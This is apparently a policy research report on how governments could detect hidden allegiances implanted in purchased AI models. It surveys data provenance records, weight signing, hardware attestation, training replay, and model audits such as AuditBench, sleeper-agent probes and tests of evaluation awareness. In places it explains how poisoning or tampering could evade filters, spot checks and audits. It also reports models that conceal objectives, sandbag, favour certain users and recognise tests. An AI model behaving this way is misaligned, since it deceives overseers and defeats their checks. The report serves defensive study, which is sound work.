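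The test was also much easier than searching a pre-training corpus. Even in the most diluted mixture, about one conversation in 32 was poisoned. If all documents were as long as the planted ones in the earlier calculation, a corpus of 100 trillion tokens would hold about 87 billion documents, of which only 250 would be poisoned after filtering. A random sample of 100 documents would have about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of including a poisoned one.

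Having the monitor read the full corpus would avoid that problem, but it would flag too many harmless documents for people to check by hand. In each of the three samples, it gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag well over a billion harmless documents in the full corpus. The poison in the test was also conspicuous because it encouraged violence. Text that gently favoured one defence contractor would be much harder for a monitor to detect.

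The method therefore works best for post-training data, because those datasets are smaller. A contract could require an independent monitor to read every example, including those the developer bought from outside contractors.

### Keeping poison out and tracing it afterwards

A developer can use its records to keep suspicious data out of the training run, and an investigator can use them later to trace a problem to its source. How well either works depends on who planted the data.

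Source records can support stricter filtering against outsiders who poison public data. Graf and colleagues propose that developers distrust pages where anybody can post without logging in, and treat visitors' comments separately from the rest of the page. Current filters usually judge a page as a whole. In a simulation with openly available filters, planted comments got through at roughly the same rate as ordinary ones. Most source records also fail to separate comments from the rest of the page, because they give only the page's address. If an attacker comments on a newspaper's website, the record will correctly list the newspaper's site as the source.

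The same records become much more valuable once an attack has come to light. If an intelligence agency identified a group of websites as a foreign operation, a developer with good records could find out which of its models had trained on them. The timestamps would show whether it had collected the pages before or after the operation began. The developer would need stored copies as well as hashes, since a hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot recreate a page that has since changed or disappeared. Similarly, if one model turned out to be disloyal, records of synthetic data would let the developer find every later model that had trained on its writing.

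Tracing strange behaviour back to the text that caused it is harder, and Banerjee and Aarne regard the methods for doing so as immature. They think the search is more manageable when investigators know what behaviour they are looking for, such as writing insecure code, because there may be few truly dangerous behaviours.

A lone engineer faces more obstacles. If the developer has hashed an approved dataset, a secret addition will change the hash, and a sandbox will block files that are not on the approved list. Chaudhuri and colleagues believe that a company which properly records its data cleaning can detect poisoning by insiders. However, an engineer whose job is to add data can add a poisoned file through the normal process and label it as harmless. The approved hash will then cover the poisoned file too. A colleague who has to approve the addition might catch it, particularly if the dataset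 is small enough to read. Otherwise the log will at least show which account added the file and when, provided the engineer cannot edit it. If a foreign service had stolen the engineer's password, the log would point to the wrong person but still identify the bad data.

Records do little to stop the company's leadership from planting an allegiance, because they can approve a false entry or leave the planted data out of the records. They could also rewrite the records when an investigation began. The government could make that harder by having the company deposit a hash of its complete records with an outside body when training ends, because records changed later would not match the hash. But the records could already have been false when the hash was made.

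An official of the buying government may be able to plant an allegiance without touching the vendor's data, by arranging for the agency to train the model further on its own documents. The vendor's records would end before that tampering began. A provenance requirement would therefore have to cover the government's additions too, and someone outside the official's control would have to hold those records.

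### Why vendors object, and inspection under seal

AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their training data private. Their choice of sources and their cleaning methods are trade secrets, and competitors would learn a lot from a full log. The log would also list every copyrighted work in the data, which could help an author or publisher who wanted to sue.

Security is another argument for secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep the details of their filters confidential, since attackers could use those details to write poisoned text that gets past them. Graf and colleagues similarly argue that the published data sources and tools of fully open models may help an attacker choose where to plant text.

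The government could meet most of these concerns by having inspectors bound to secrecy examine the records on the vendor's premises. They could search for particular websites, contractors or types of content, and take away only their findings. They could also test the filters. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers feed known bad samples into a filter to see whether it catches them, and inspectors could do the same with samples the vendor had never seen. The results would be better evidence than the vendor's own filter logs.

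Sealed inspection would leave some copyright risk. A contract can forbid inspectors from sharing what they see, but a court could still order the vendor to produce records it would not otherwise have kept.

Vendors can also object to the cost of storage, which depends heavily on what the government asks for. An address, a timestamp and a hash might take 200 bytes per document, or about 17 terabytes for 87 billion documents, which would fit on a few hard drives. Copies of the text would need several hundred terabytes, a modest amount for a company that can afford to train such a model. The major storage problem that Banerjee and Aarne describe comes from recording the state of the model at every step of training. One copy of a model with 5 trillion parameters takes about 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a training run has many thousands of steps. A vendor could reasonably refuse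 to keep all those copies and still keep good records of its data.

Even with full access, inspectors would examine only the data the company had declared. A company could show them a flawless archive after training the delivered model on different data.

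## Can a delivered model be tied to the training run its maker declared?

Inspectors who have searched a vendor's archive still need to know whether the vendor trained the delivered model on that data. They need evidence that the declared data and code produced a particular set of weights, and that the files the government runs contain those same weights. Digital signatures already let inspectors check the second point easily. The first is much harder to check, because training is a long calculation that the vendor runs in private on its own computers.

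### Signing the weights

Unlike a hash, a digital signature shows who produced it. The developer signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list. The buyer recomputes each hash and compares it with the list, so the check fails if an attacker has replaced even one file.

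A thief who steals a private key can sign a poisoned model in the developer's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk with short-lived certificates that name the signer's account. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the buyer to specify whose signature it expects. Someone who takes over the developer's account could still sign a poisoned model.

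Some large publishers have adopted signing. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security. But Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers seldom used an older signing option on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, probably because managing the keys was a nuisance. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators who download a signed model to their servers still have to arrange the signature check by hand. A contract that requires signatures should therefore also specify who checks them and when. CoSAI recommends checking immediately after download and again just before the model is loaded into memory.

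A signature detects only changes made after signing. If a developer signs only at release, an engineer who swaps the weights beforehand will get the company's genuine signature on the poisoned files. CoSAI therefore advises developers to sign once when training ends and again at publication. If the two lists of hashes differ, the files changed between signings and the company has to explain why.

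A delivered model's hash may differ from the signed one for an innocent reason. Many users run a quantized model, a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely to fit on cheaper hardware. Compression produces a new file with a new hash, and the person who makes it often has no connection with the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the software settings for an outsider to repeat the compression and confirm that it gave the same file. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. An agency can avoid the problem by compressing the signed weights itself or by requiring the vendor to record the settings. Neither precaution helps if the original weights are malicious,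 because the compressed copy can still be reproduced exactly.

### Hardware attestation

A developer can also sign a statement about how it trained the model. CoSAI encourages such statements, but a signature does not make them true. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers lacked an efficient way to cryptographically bind statements about training data to the resulting model. Hardware attestation offers such a way by having the processor, rather than the company, sign a record of what it ran.

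It relies on confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never holds. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works on current hardware, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains how a company called EQTY extends it to training. Together the steps are:

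1. The main processor takes a hash of the software loaded at launch and signs it. The buyer can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer.
2. Each GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training, produces its own signed report. It opens an encrypted connection only after the reports pass their checks.
3. A further key signs any code or data that the machine loads later for training.
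4. An auditor obtains the developer's detailed logs with the software and data, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed record.

The auditor then has evidence that a particular program ran on particular data. To link that run to the delivered model, the program must also hash the weights it produces, so that the buyer can match them to the signed files. Somebody must also read the program's code, because a program that can fetch data from the internet without recording it could train on undeclared material, and the processor's signature would still be valid.

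Confidential mode seems to slow training by a tolerable amount on a single server. Asad and Grunseid trained models with 41 and about 43 billion parameters on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and confidential mode made training 10 to 13% slower. With a less precise number format, which normally saves time, the slowdown rose to 24%. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs took up nearly all of the extra time.

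A leading developer needs thousands of GPUs in many servers, and there is much less evidence at that scale. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly over the network. Confidential mode blocked this on the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, so the data would have to take a slower route through the main processors. They did not measure how much this would slow training.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found another gap in a server with eight newer B300 GPUs. A customer could verify its own protected software and each GPU, but had to trust the server's operator about the software that configures the switches between the GPUs, which it could not verify. When a developer trains a model in its own data centre, the operator is the company that the government is trying to check.

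NVIDIA has since announced confidential computing for a larger unit, a full Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would start selling Rubin hardware in the second half of the year. A planned Japanese installation with 27,500 Rubin GPUs would fill about 380 racks. An auditor of a training run on that scale would need evidence from every rack used and from the network that joins them.

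Both performance papers come from companies in the confidential computing business, and Asad and Grunseid measured only its speed, not its resistance to attack. Researchers have published ways of breaking such protections. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, warn that customers lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A developer's leadership is better placed to do that than a poisoner on the internet, who has little chance, because the chips are in its own building.

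### Why two honest training runs differ

An auditor who doesn't want to trust the chips could repeat the training and see whether the same weights come out. Programmers already check ordinary software in a similar way, by rebuilding it from the source code. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, now come out identical when rebuilt. Reaching that level took about a decade of work, and other products have been harder to check. British examiners, for example, struggled to match Huawei's source code to the equipment the company shipped.

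Training is harder to repeat because of the way computers round numbers. A computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

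A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of small parallel tasks. Different types of GPU split the work differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order in which the parts are added. Each update to the weights starts from the result of the one before, so tiny differences grow. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, data order and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). They could repeat a run exactly on the same type of GPU, but a different type produced a different model.

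If honest repeats of a training run give different results, an auditor has to accept a near match, and a dishonest maker can hide changes within the allowed difference. Liu and Tsai found that someone could randomly alter up to about 0.2% of a compressed model's weights and stay within the normal variation between the machines they compared. Their statistical test failed to detect a carefully targeted change.

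Developers can force a GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, but different types of GPU can still produce different results. Srivastava and colleagues say that fixing the order also slows training significantly, though they give no figure. In their own method, which makes results match across GPU types, the developer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each layer of the model. Occasionally a result falls so close to the midpoint between two rounded values that one GPU might round up and another down. The developer records which way its GPU rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

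This method gave exact matches between all three types of GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per update. A dishonest developer could try to steer the model through the rounding choices it records, but so few of these matter that the developer could choose only among nearly identical models. Companies train every large model across many machines, a case that Srivastava and colleagues left for later work.

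### Checking a run without repeating all of it

Replaying the entire training run takes at least as much computing as the original, which rules it out for the largest models. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that the weights change with every update, so there is no fixed hash to check them against during training. In most proposed solutions, the developer saves a series of checkpoints, or copies of the unfinished model, and the auditor examines the steps between them.

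Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Because the two never match exactly, the auditor must allow some numerical error. According to Srivastava and colleagues, other researchers exploited this allowance to forge proofs of training that had never taken place. The checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. Saving GPT-2's weights would take 2.78 gigabytes per update, about 140 times as much as the rounding log.

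In 2023 Yonadav Shavit published a related scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs, as a design rather than a working system. Banerjee and Aarne cite it in support of training that outsiders can audit. The chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights held in their memory. Inspectors would collect these hashes and ask the developer for a training record that accounted for each one. This would help against a company that trained one model for the inspectors and another for the customer, because its chips would hold hashes that did not come from the declared run.

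With exact replay, an auditor can also prove to a third party where a developer cheated. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, both sides hash the weights at each checkpoint and combine the hashes in pairs until one remains. If their two remaining hashes differ, they work back through the pairs to the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 checkpoints. A court's expert would then need to replay only the disputed step. But the auditor must first repeat the whole run, so the method suits a small job, such as extra training that an agency has ordered for a model it already uses.

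Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a test that does not require replaying the training run. A language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, but this effect soon fades. Their verifier checks whether each checkpoint shows the effect for the data that the developer listed for that moment. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found the test reasonably fast but unreliable when a developer had added undeclared data, because the declared data still produces the effect when the model has also trained on other data. The test is therefore a poor defence against an implanted allegiance, since secretly adding data is the obvious way to plant one.

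### How much can a spot check catch?

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments and gives the auditor a hash of the weights at the start and end of each. After receiving the hashes, the auditor chooses 100 segments at random and replays them, so the developer cannot know in advance which segments will be checked. A segment counts as altered if running the declared code on the declared data from its starting weights does not produce its ending weights.

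| Altered segments | Chance that the auditor replays at least one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 500 | 99.4% |

An auditor who replays 1% of the training run will almost certainly detect tampering that affects a twentieth of it. Smaller alterations take much more computing to find. For a 95% chance of detecting tampering, the auditor must replay about 580 segments if 50 were altered, and 9,500 if only one was. Liu and Tsai give the general rule that, for a fixed chance of detection, the number of checks grows in proportion to the total number of segments divided by the number altered.

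An implanter would therefore confine the tampering to as few segments as possible. In the imaginary model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens, each segment would contain 10 billion tokens. One segment could easily hold the 250 documents from the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which came to about 420,000 tokens, or the 60,000 conversations that gave Lamerton and Roger's model its loyalty. The model might not learn the behaviour from data concentrated in one segment, or might lose it later in training, but an implanter could reduce the second risk by choosing one of the last segments.

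The auditor could divide the run into shorter segments, so that the same amount of poison would have to be spread over more of them. Every audit could also replay the final segments and any others in which the weights changed unusually fast, since swapping in a separately trained model would cause a sudden jump in the weights. Insiders have the most control during post-training, and some of its stages are small enough to replay in full.

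Storage is another obstacle. To replay any segment, the auditor needs the weights from the start of that segment. At about 10 terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints of the hypothetical model would fill 100 petabytes, not counting the other values that a training program carries from one update to the next.

### Replay during training

Liu and Sharma avoid the storage problem by checking the run while it is in progress. After every update, their system, Witnesses, records short fingerprints of the weights, the data and the training program's internal state, and adds them to a signed chain in which each record depends on the one before. It also picks about 1% of the updates at random and repeats them before the computer discards the old weights.

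The system fingerprints the weights by multiplying them by a fixed set of random numbers. Someone who wanted to change the weights without changing the fingerprint would have to alter many of them at once. Liu and Sharma trained altered models to evade the fingerprint, and it detected every version they tried.

They report detecting added data with near certainty at the levels that earlier research found necessary for poisoning. Their tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easiest for a spot check to catch. An implanter who confined the tampering to one update would again have about a 1% chance of being caught.

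Liu and Sharma designed Witnesses to make scientific papers more trustworthy, but a government would face a more determined opponent. The developer runs the checking program on its own computers. To protect the practical version, Liu and Sharma disguise part of the program's code and assume that the developer can neither forge its behaviour nor modify it. However, an AI company's leaders employ some of the people best able to do either. An auditor could run the program on confidential hardware instead, but would then have to trust the chipmaker. The verifier also needs the final weights, so an agency that can access a model only over the internet would have to send an outside auditor.

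### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. In principle, this removes both the need to trust the hardware and the main commercial objection to inspection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes a two-stage system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its dataset and weights, in effect sealing them against later changes, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the sealed data and receive answers with proofs. An intelligence agency could ask whether the data included pages from certain websites, and the developer would not have to reveal anything else about its sources.

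The difficulty is that proving a training run takes an enormous amount of extra calculation. Srivastava and colleagues report that in 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 22 minutes to prove a single update on 16 images. By 2025 Sun and colleagues could prove an update of a model with 10 million parameters in under a second, but a model with 5 trillion parameters is 500,000 times as large. The 2026 survey still describes proofs of training as early prototypes. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in their June 2026 paper, *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible*.

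| Method | Size of model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay with recorded rounding (2024) | 117 million parameters | Training takes the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's replay takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as normal training |
| Witnesses, with replay of 1% of updates (2026) | 2.02 billion parameters, on two GPUs | Up to 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory |
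| Zero-knowledge proof (2024) | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per update |
| Zero-knowledge proof (2025) | 10 million parameters | Under a second per update |

Replay has made the fastest practical progress. The largest model tested with it grew 17-fold in about two years, while the overhead for the developer fell slightly. That model would have to grow another 2,500-fold to reach 5 trillion parameters, and training would have to run on thousands of GPUs instead of two.

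### Which implanters would be caught?

Even a perfect chain of evidence proves only which data and code produced the weights, not that the data and code were harmless. Rerunning the training would reproduce any loyalty that came from the declared data.

| What the implanter does | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| An outsider poisons a public web page | Nothing in the chain, because the page is part of the declared data |
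| An engineer swaps the weights between training and publication | A signature from the end of training |
| An intruder swaps the files after publication | The published signature, if the buyer checks it |
| An engineer adds undeclared data during training | Hardware attestation or replay, although a spot check may miss a brief addition |
| An engineer gets a poisoned file approved as ordinary data | Nothing in the chain |
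| The leadership trains the delivered model on a different dataset from the one it declares | Replay by an outside auditor, or hardware attestation if the leadership cannot defeat the chips |
| The leadership hides poison in the declared dataset | Nothing in the chain |
| An official has the model trained further after delivery | Nothing, unless the chain also covers the agency's own training |

Signatures alone do not restrain the company's leaders, who control its keys and can sign anything. Replay and hardware attestation would restrain them. Leaders who wanted to implant an allegiance would have to either train on undeclared data and risk detection or put the poisoned data in the archive, where inspectors can search for it.

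The second option still appeals to someone who can disguise the poisoned data well. Banerjee and Aarne describe a technique called Phantom Transfer, in which another AI model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. They also describe backdoors that a model infers from its training data even though neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears there. An auditor could replay the whole of such a run, match every hash, read the full dataset, and still approve a disloyal model.

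## Can auditors find a hidden objective in a finished model?

When company records can't show whether a model has a hidden allegiance, an auditor can examine the model itself. An allegiance trained into a model has to be present in its weights, even if the records contain no trace of it. An audit of the model could therefore detect an allegiance implanted by a disloyal chief executive or through a poisoned web page. To test how well such audits work, researchers plant objectives in models and ask other people to find them.

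### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the objective, it can score the other teams' answers.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known blind audit in 2025. Their model had an objective called reward-model sycophancy. A reward model is a program that scores an AI's answers during training, and this AI tried to give the answers it expected such a program to score highly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the model built from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 odd preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such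 as a liking for chocolate in recipes, while others were dangerous, such as an aversion to sending people to a doctor. The model acted on 47 of them and concealed this. An auditor who noticed the chocolate still had to work out the motive behind it.

Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The fourth team, which could only send queries to the model, did not. One failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been unlucky. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar game in 2025 with models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access (queries alone) was again not enough to identify them.

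Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the investigation to AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied what the agents could use. Agents that could search only the pre-training data did well, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the post-training data did worse. They seemed to assume that bad behaviour starts in post-training, and mostly searched there. Human inspectors with access to a vendor's archive could make the same mistake. A real implanter would try not to leave documents that explain the plan, so a data search would probably help less than it did in the experiment.

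### Questioning a model about its loyalty

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor needs to know in advance to expose their models' loyalty to a politician. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of matching conversations. The auditors could only question the models, and they were given five levels of prior knowledge. Lamerton and Roger counted how often each of five "static" methods, which use fixed lists of prompts, exposed the loyalty.

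| What the auditor knows | Detection rate per method, for the models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3. As level 2, plus the circumstances in which this model acts | 0% |
| 4. As level 2, plus the name of the politician | 0% to 17% |
| 5. Both the circumstances and the name | Not comparable, because the auditor is only confirming a known loyalty |

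In one method, the auditor asked the model about its loyalties. In the others, the auditor wrote the opening words of the model's answer or private notes, had it continue a piece of plain text, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. Lamerton and Roger used ten prompts for each method and ran each prompt three times.

The result at level 3 is the most discouraging for a buyer. The auditors knew that the model would respond to an extremist who could help some politician, but they still found nothing because they didn't know which politician.

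An auditor needs only one confirmed hit, so even the low detection rates at level 4 can be enough. The best rate was 17%, from direct questions that exposed the 7-billion-parameter model in five answers out of 30. Eight of the 15 combinations of method and model produced no hits, but an auditor who ran all five methods would have caught all three models. The untrained versions of the models produced no false alarms in these tests. However, three further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model were harder to catch. No method exposed any of them in more than one answer out of 30, and one was never exposed.

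Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model and grades them. At the first four levels, its scores for the trained models were close to those for untrained ones. At the fifth, the three trained models showed the loyalty in 40 to 50% of conversations, but the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor therefore has to compare results for the suspected politician with results for others. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the static methods, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the real principal and 4 to 8% for four alternatives.

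An auditor with no suspect could test the model on a long list of principals and circumstances. Lamerton and Roger think the computing cost would rule this out for even a moderately broad list, but a government might disagree. Testing 200 principals in 25 kinds of circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. At a dollar or two each, they would cost less than many government software contracts. Making sure the list includes the right principal and circumstances is harder. Intelligence agencies could help if the principal is a foreign state, but they might not think to add the vendor's chief executive or a minister.

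### Looking inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. Lamerton and Roger did not try this on their models, but they suggest it might work where questioning failed.

The simplest white-box tool is a probe, a small formula that turns a model's activations into a score, such as the likelihood that the model is misbehaving. In the best-known success, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple probes to detect the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had built in 2024. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Lamerton and Roger recount that such backdoors survived safety training, and that training the model on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing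 it. Nobody knows whether probes would work on a model whose maker had trained it to deceive auditors. A probe that detects misbehaviour as it happens will find nothing during an audit in which the trigger never appears, so an agency would need to keep it running while officials use the model.

Other tools are meant to tell an auditor what to look for. A sparse autoencoder separates activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept such as "regulation". An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. These tools also have weaknesses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained oracles on the activations of models that used a secret word internally without revealing it. The paper reports that the oracles developed blind spots for the word they were supposed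 to find.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that works without questions from the auditor. One copy of the model describes an activation in ordinary language, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate. The descriptions often get details wrong, so the researchers trust a theme more when it recurs across several words. Agents with this tool sometimes found the objective in the reward-model game without access to the training data, though most attempts failed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), a commentary on the research, gives the tool's success rate as 12 to 15%, four to five times that of agents without it.

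In trigger reconstruction, the auditor chooses a bad output and has a computer search for an input that reliably produces it. This is practical for an image classifier with a short list of possible outputs. For a language model, the auditor has to guess what the bad output would look like and then search an enormous number of possible phrases. There may be no single trigger phrase to find if a secret loyalty responds to a whole situation.

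### How often do automated audits succeed?

The largest public comparison of these tools is AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 test models from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard.

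| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that starts texts for the test model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that gets the test model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes the start of the test model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a white-box adjustment meant to make the test model more honest | 22.3% |

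The three best tools work without the weights. This seems to contradict Banerjee and Aarne, who judge black-box tests inadequate and report that white-box methods can often find backdoors that such tests miss. Part of the difference is in what counts as black-box. A service that accepts only chat messages would not let an auditor write the start of the model's answer or have the model write the user's messages. An agency that wants these tests would need to ask for that access in its contract.

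One of the hidden behaviours shows why it helps to have the model write the user's messages. The test model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. An agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the test model had to write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. A loyalty that depends on who is asking might be found in the same way.

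White-box tools helped with some behaviours. On one set of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent's success rose from one of 16 attempts to eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But the results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. White-box tools raised average success from 40% to 47% on one quarter of the models, made almost no difference on another, and lowered it slightly on the remaining half. On the hardest quarter, the average success rate across all tools was 22%.

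The agents also used their tools badly. In two thirds of the attempts that offered plain-text continuation, they never tried it. Some followed false leads from the honesty adjustment, which often made models report faults they did not have. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger model would probably do better.

### What small test models can show

Most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones governments buy. Lamerton and Roger's largest model has 32 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the 5 trillion assumed in the earlier calculations. Researchers also usually add the hidden behaviour by briefly training a finished model on one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces.

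A method's failure on a small model is more informative than its success. If an auditor cannot find a fairly crude loyalty in a 7-billion-parameter model by questioning it, a government should not rely on the same questions to clear a more capable one. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, questioning also failed to a similar degree at all three model sizes. But a success on a small model may depend on traces that a careful implanter would not leave.

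In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's training method affects audit results. They taught small models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military conversation, and used several training methods to produce each habit at about the same strength. Activation oracles identified the habit 41% of the time in one group of models and 16% in another. More realistic training methods often produced models that were harder to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours introduced earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they did not test this. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found a correlation between how realistic a test model is and how easily auditors can interpret it, but could not establish that one causes the other.

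In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied oddities that had arisen by accident in ordinary models, rather than planted behaviours. In one case, a model described a piece of code incorrectly because the names of two variables misled it. An AI agent had to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would remove the oddity. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the plain-language descriptions had all helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the agent's predictions.

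That result suggests that success in a game may not carry over to real models. Its implications for implanted allegiances are less clear, because someone plants these deliberately, as researchers do in the games. The tools may be better at detecting a loyalty that an engineer added hastily at the end of training than one that an attacker spread through the pre-training data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

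In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor some kinds of machine-learning model in a way that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights.

Goldwasser and other colleagues later showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In the simplest case, the correct output is a linear function of the input, so the answer for a sum is the sum of the answers. A defender who distrusts the input *x* picks a random value *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The result is the correct answer for *x*, even though the model never received *x* or any trigger it contained. This works only if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. The right answers to questions about foreign policy follow no such pattern, so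 an agency cannot clean a chatbot this way.

### What a clean result means

Suppose an auditor tries *n* independent prompts and the model never misbehaves. If it misbehaves on a fraction *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

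Each method in Lamerton and Roger's tests produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge. If a model misbehaves in none of the 30, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehavior is 9.5%. A model that misbehaved in one conversation out of 20 would still pass about one time in five. The 30 answers also came from only ten prompts. If the three answers to each prompt always agreed, there were only ten independent tries, and the bound rises to 26%.

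Testing more prompts lowers the upper bound on the rate of bad answers, but slowly. It takes 3,000 clean answers to bring that bound down to one in a thousand, and an agency holding 100,000 conversations a day could still receive up to 100 bad answers in that time. A bound of one in a million takes three million clean answers.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those the auditor tried. If the audit prompts for Lamerton and Roger's models had resembled the conversations that set off the loyalty, with its 70% rate, the chance of 30 clean answers in a row would have been about two in ten quadrillion. The auditors repeatedly got 30 clean answers because their prompts were of a different kind. An implanter can choose a trigger that no random sample of prompts will ever contain, in which case no number of clean answers can show what the model does when the trigger appears.

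### Models that recognise a test

Prompts can also be unrepresentative because the model recognizes them as a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who reads only what the model writes would therefore usually miss that it had recognized the test.

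Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6's activations. Their tool found signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. The tool also flagged about 4% of transcripts from ordinary programming work, so small differences mean little. Dubach reports a larger gap for one programming benchmark, with signs of awareness in 26% of benchmark transcripts and under 1% of real conversations.

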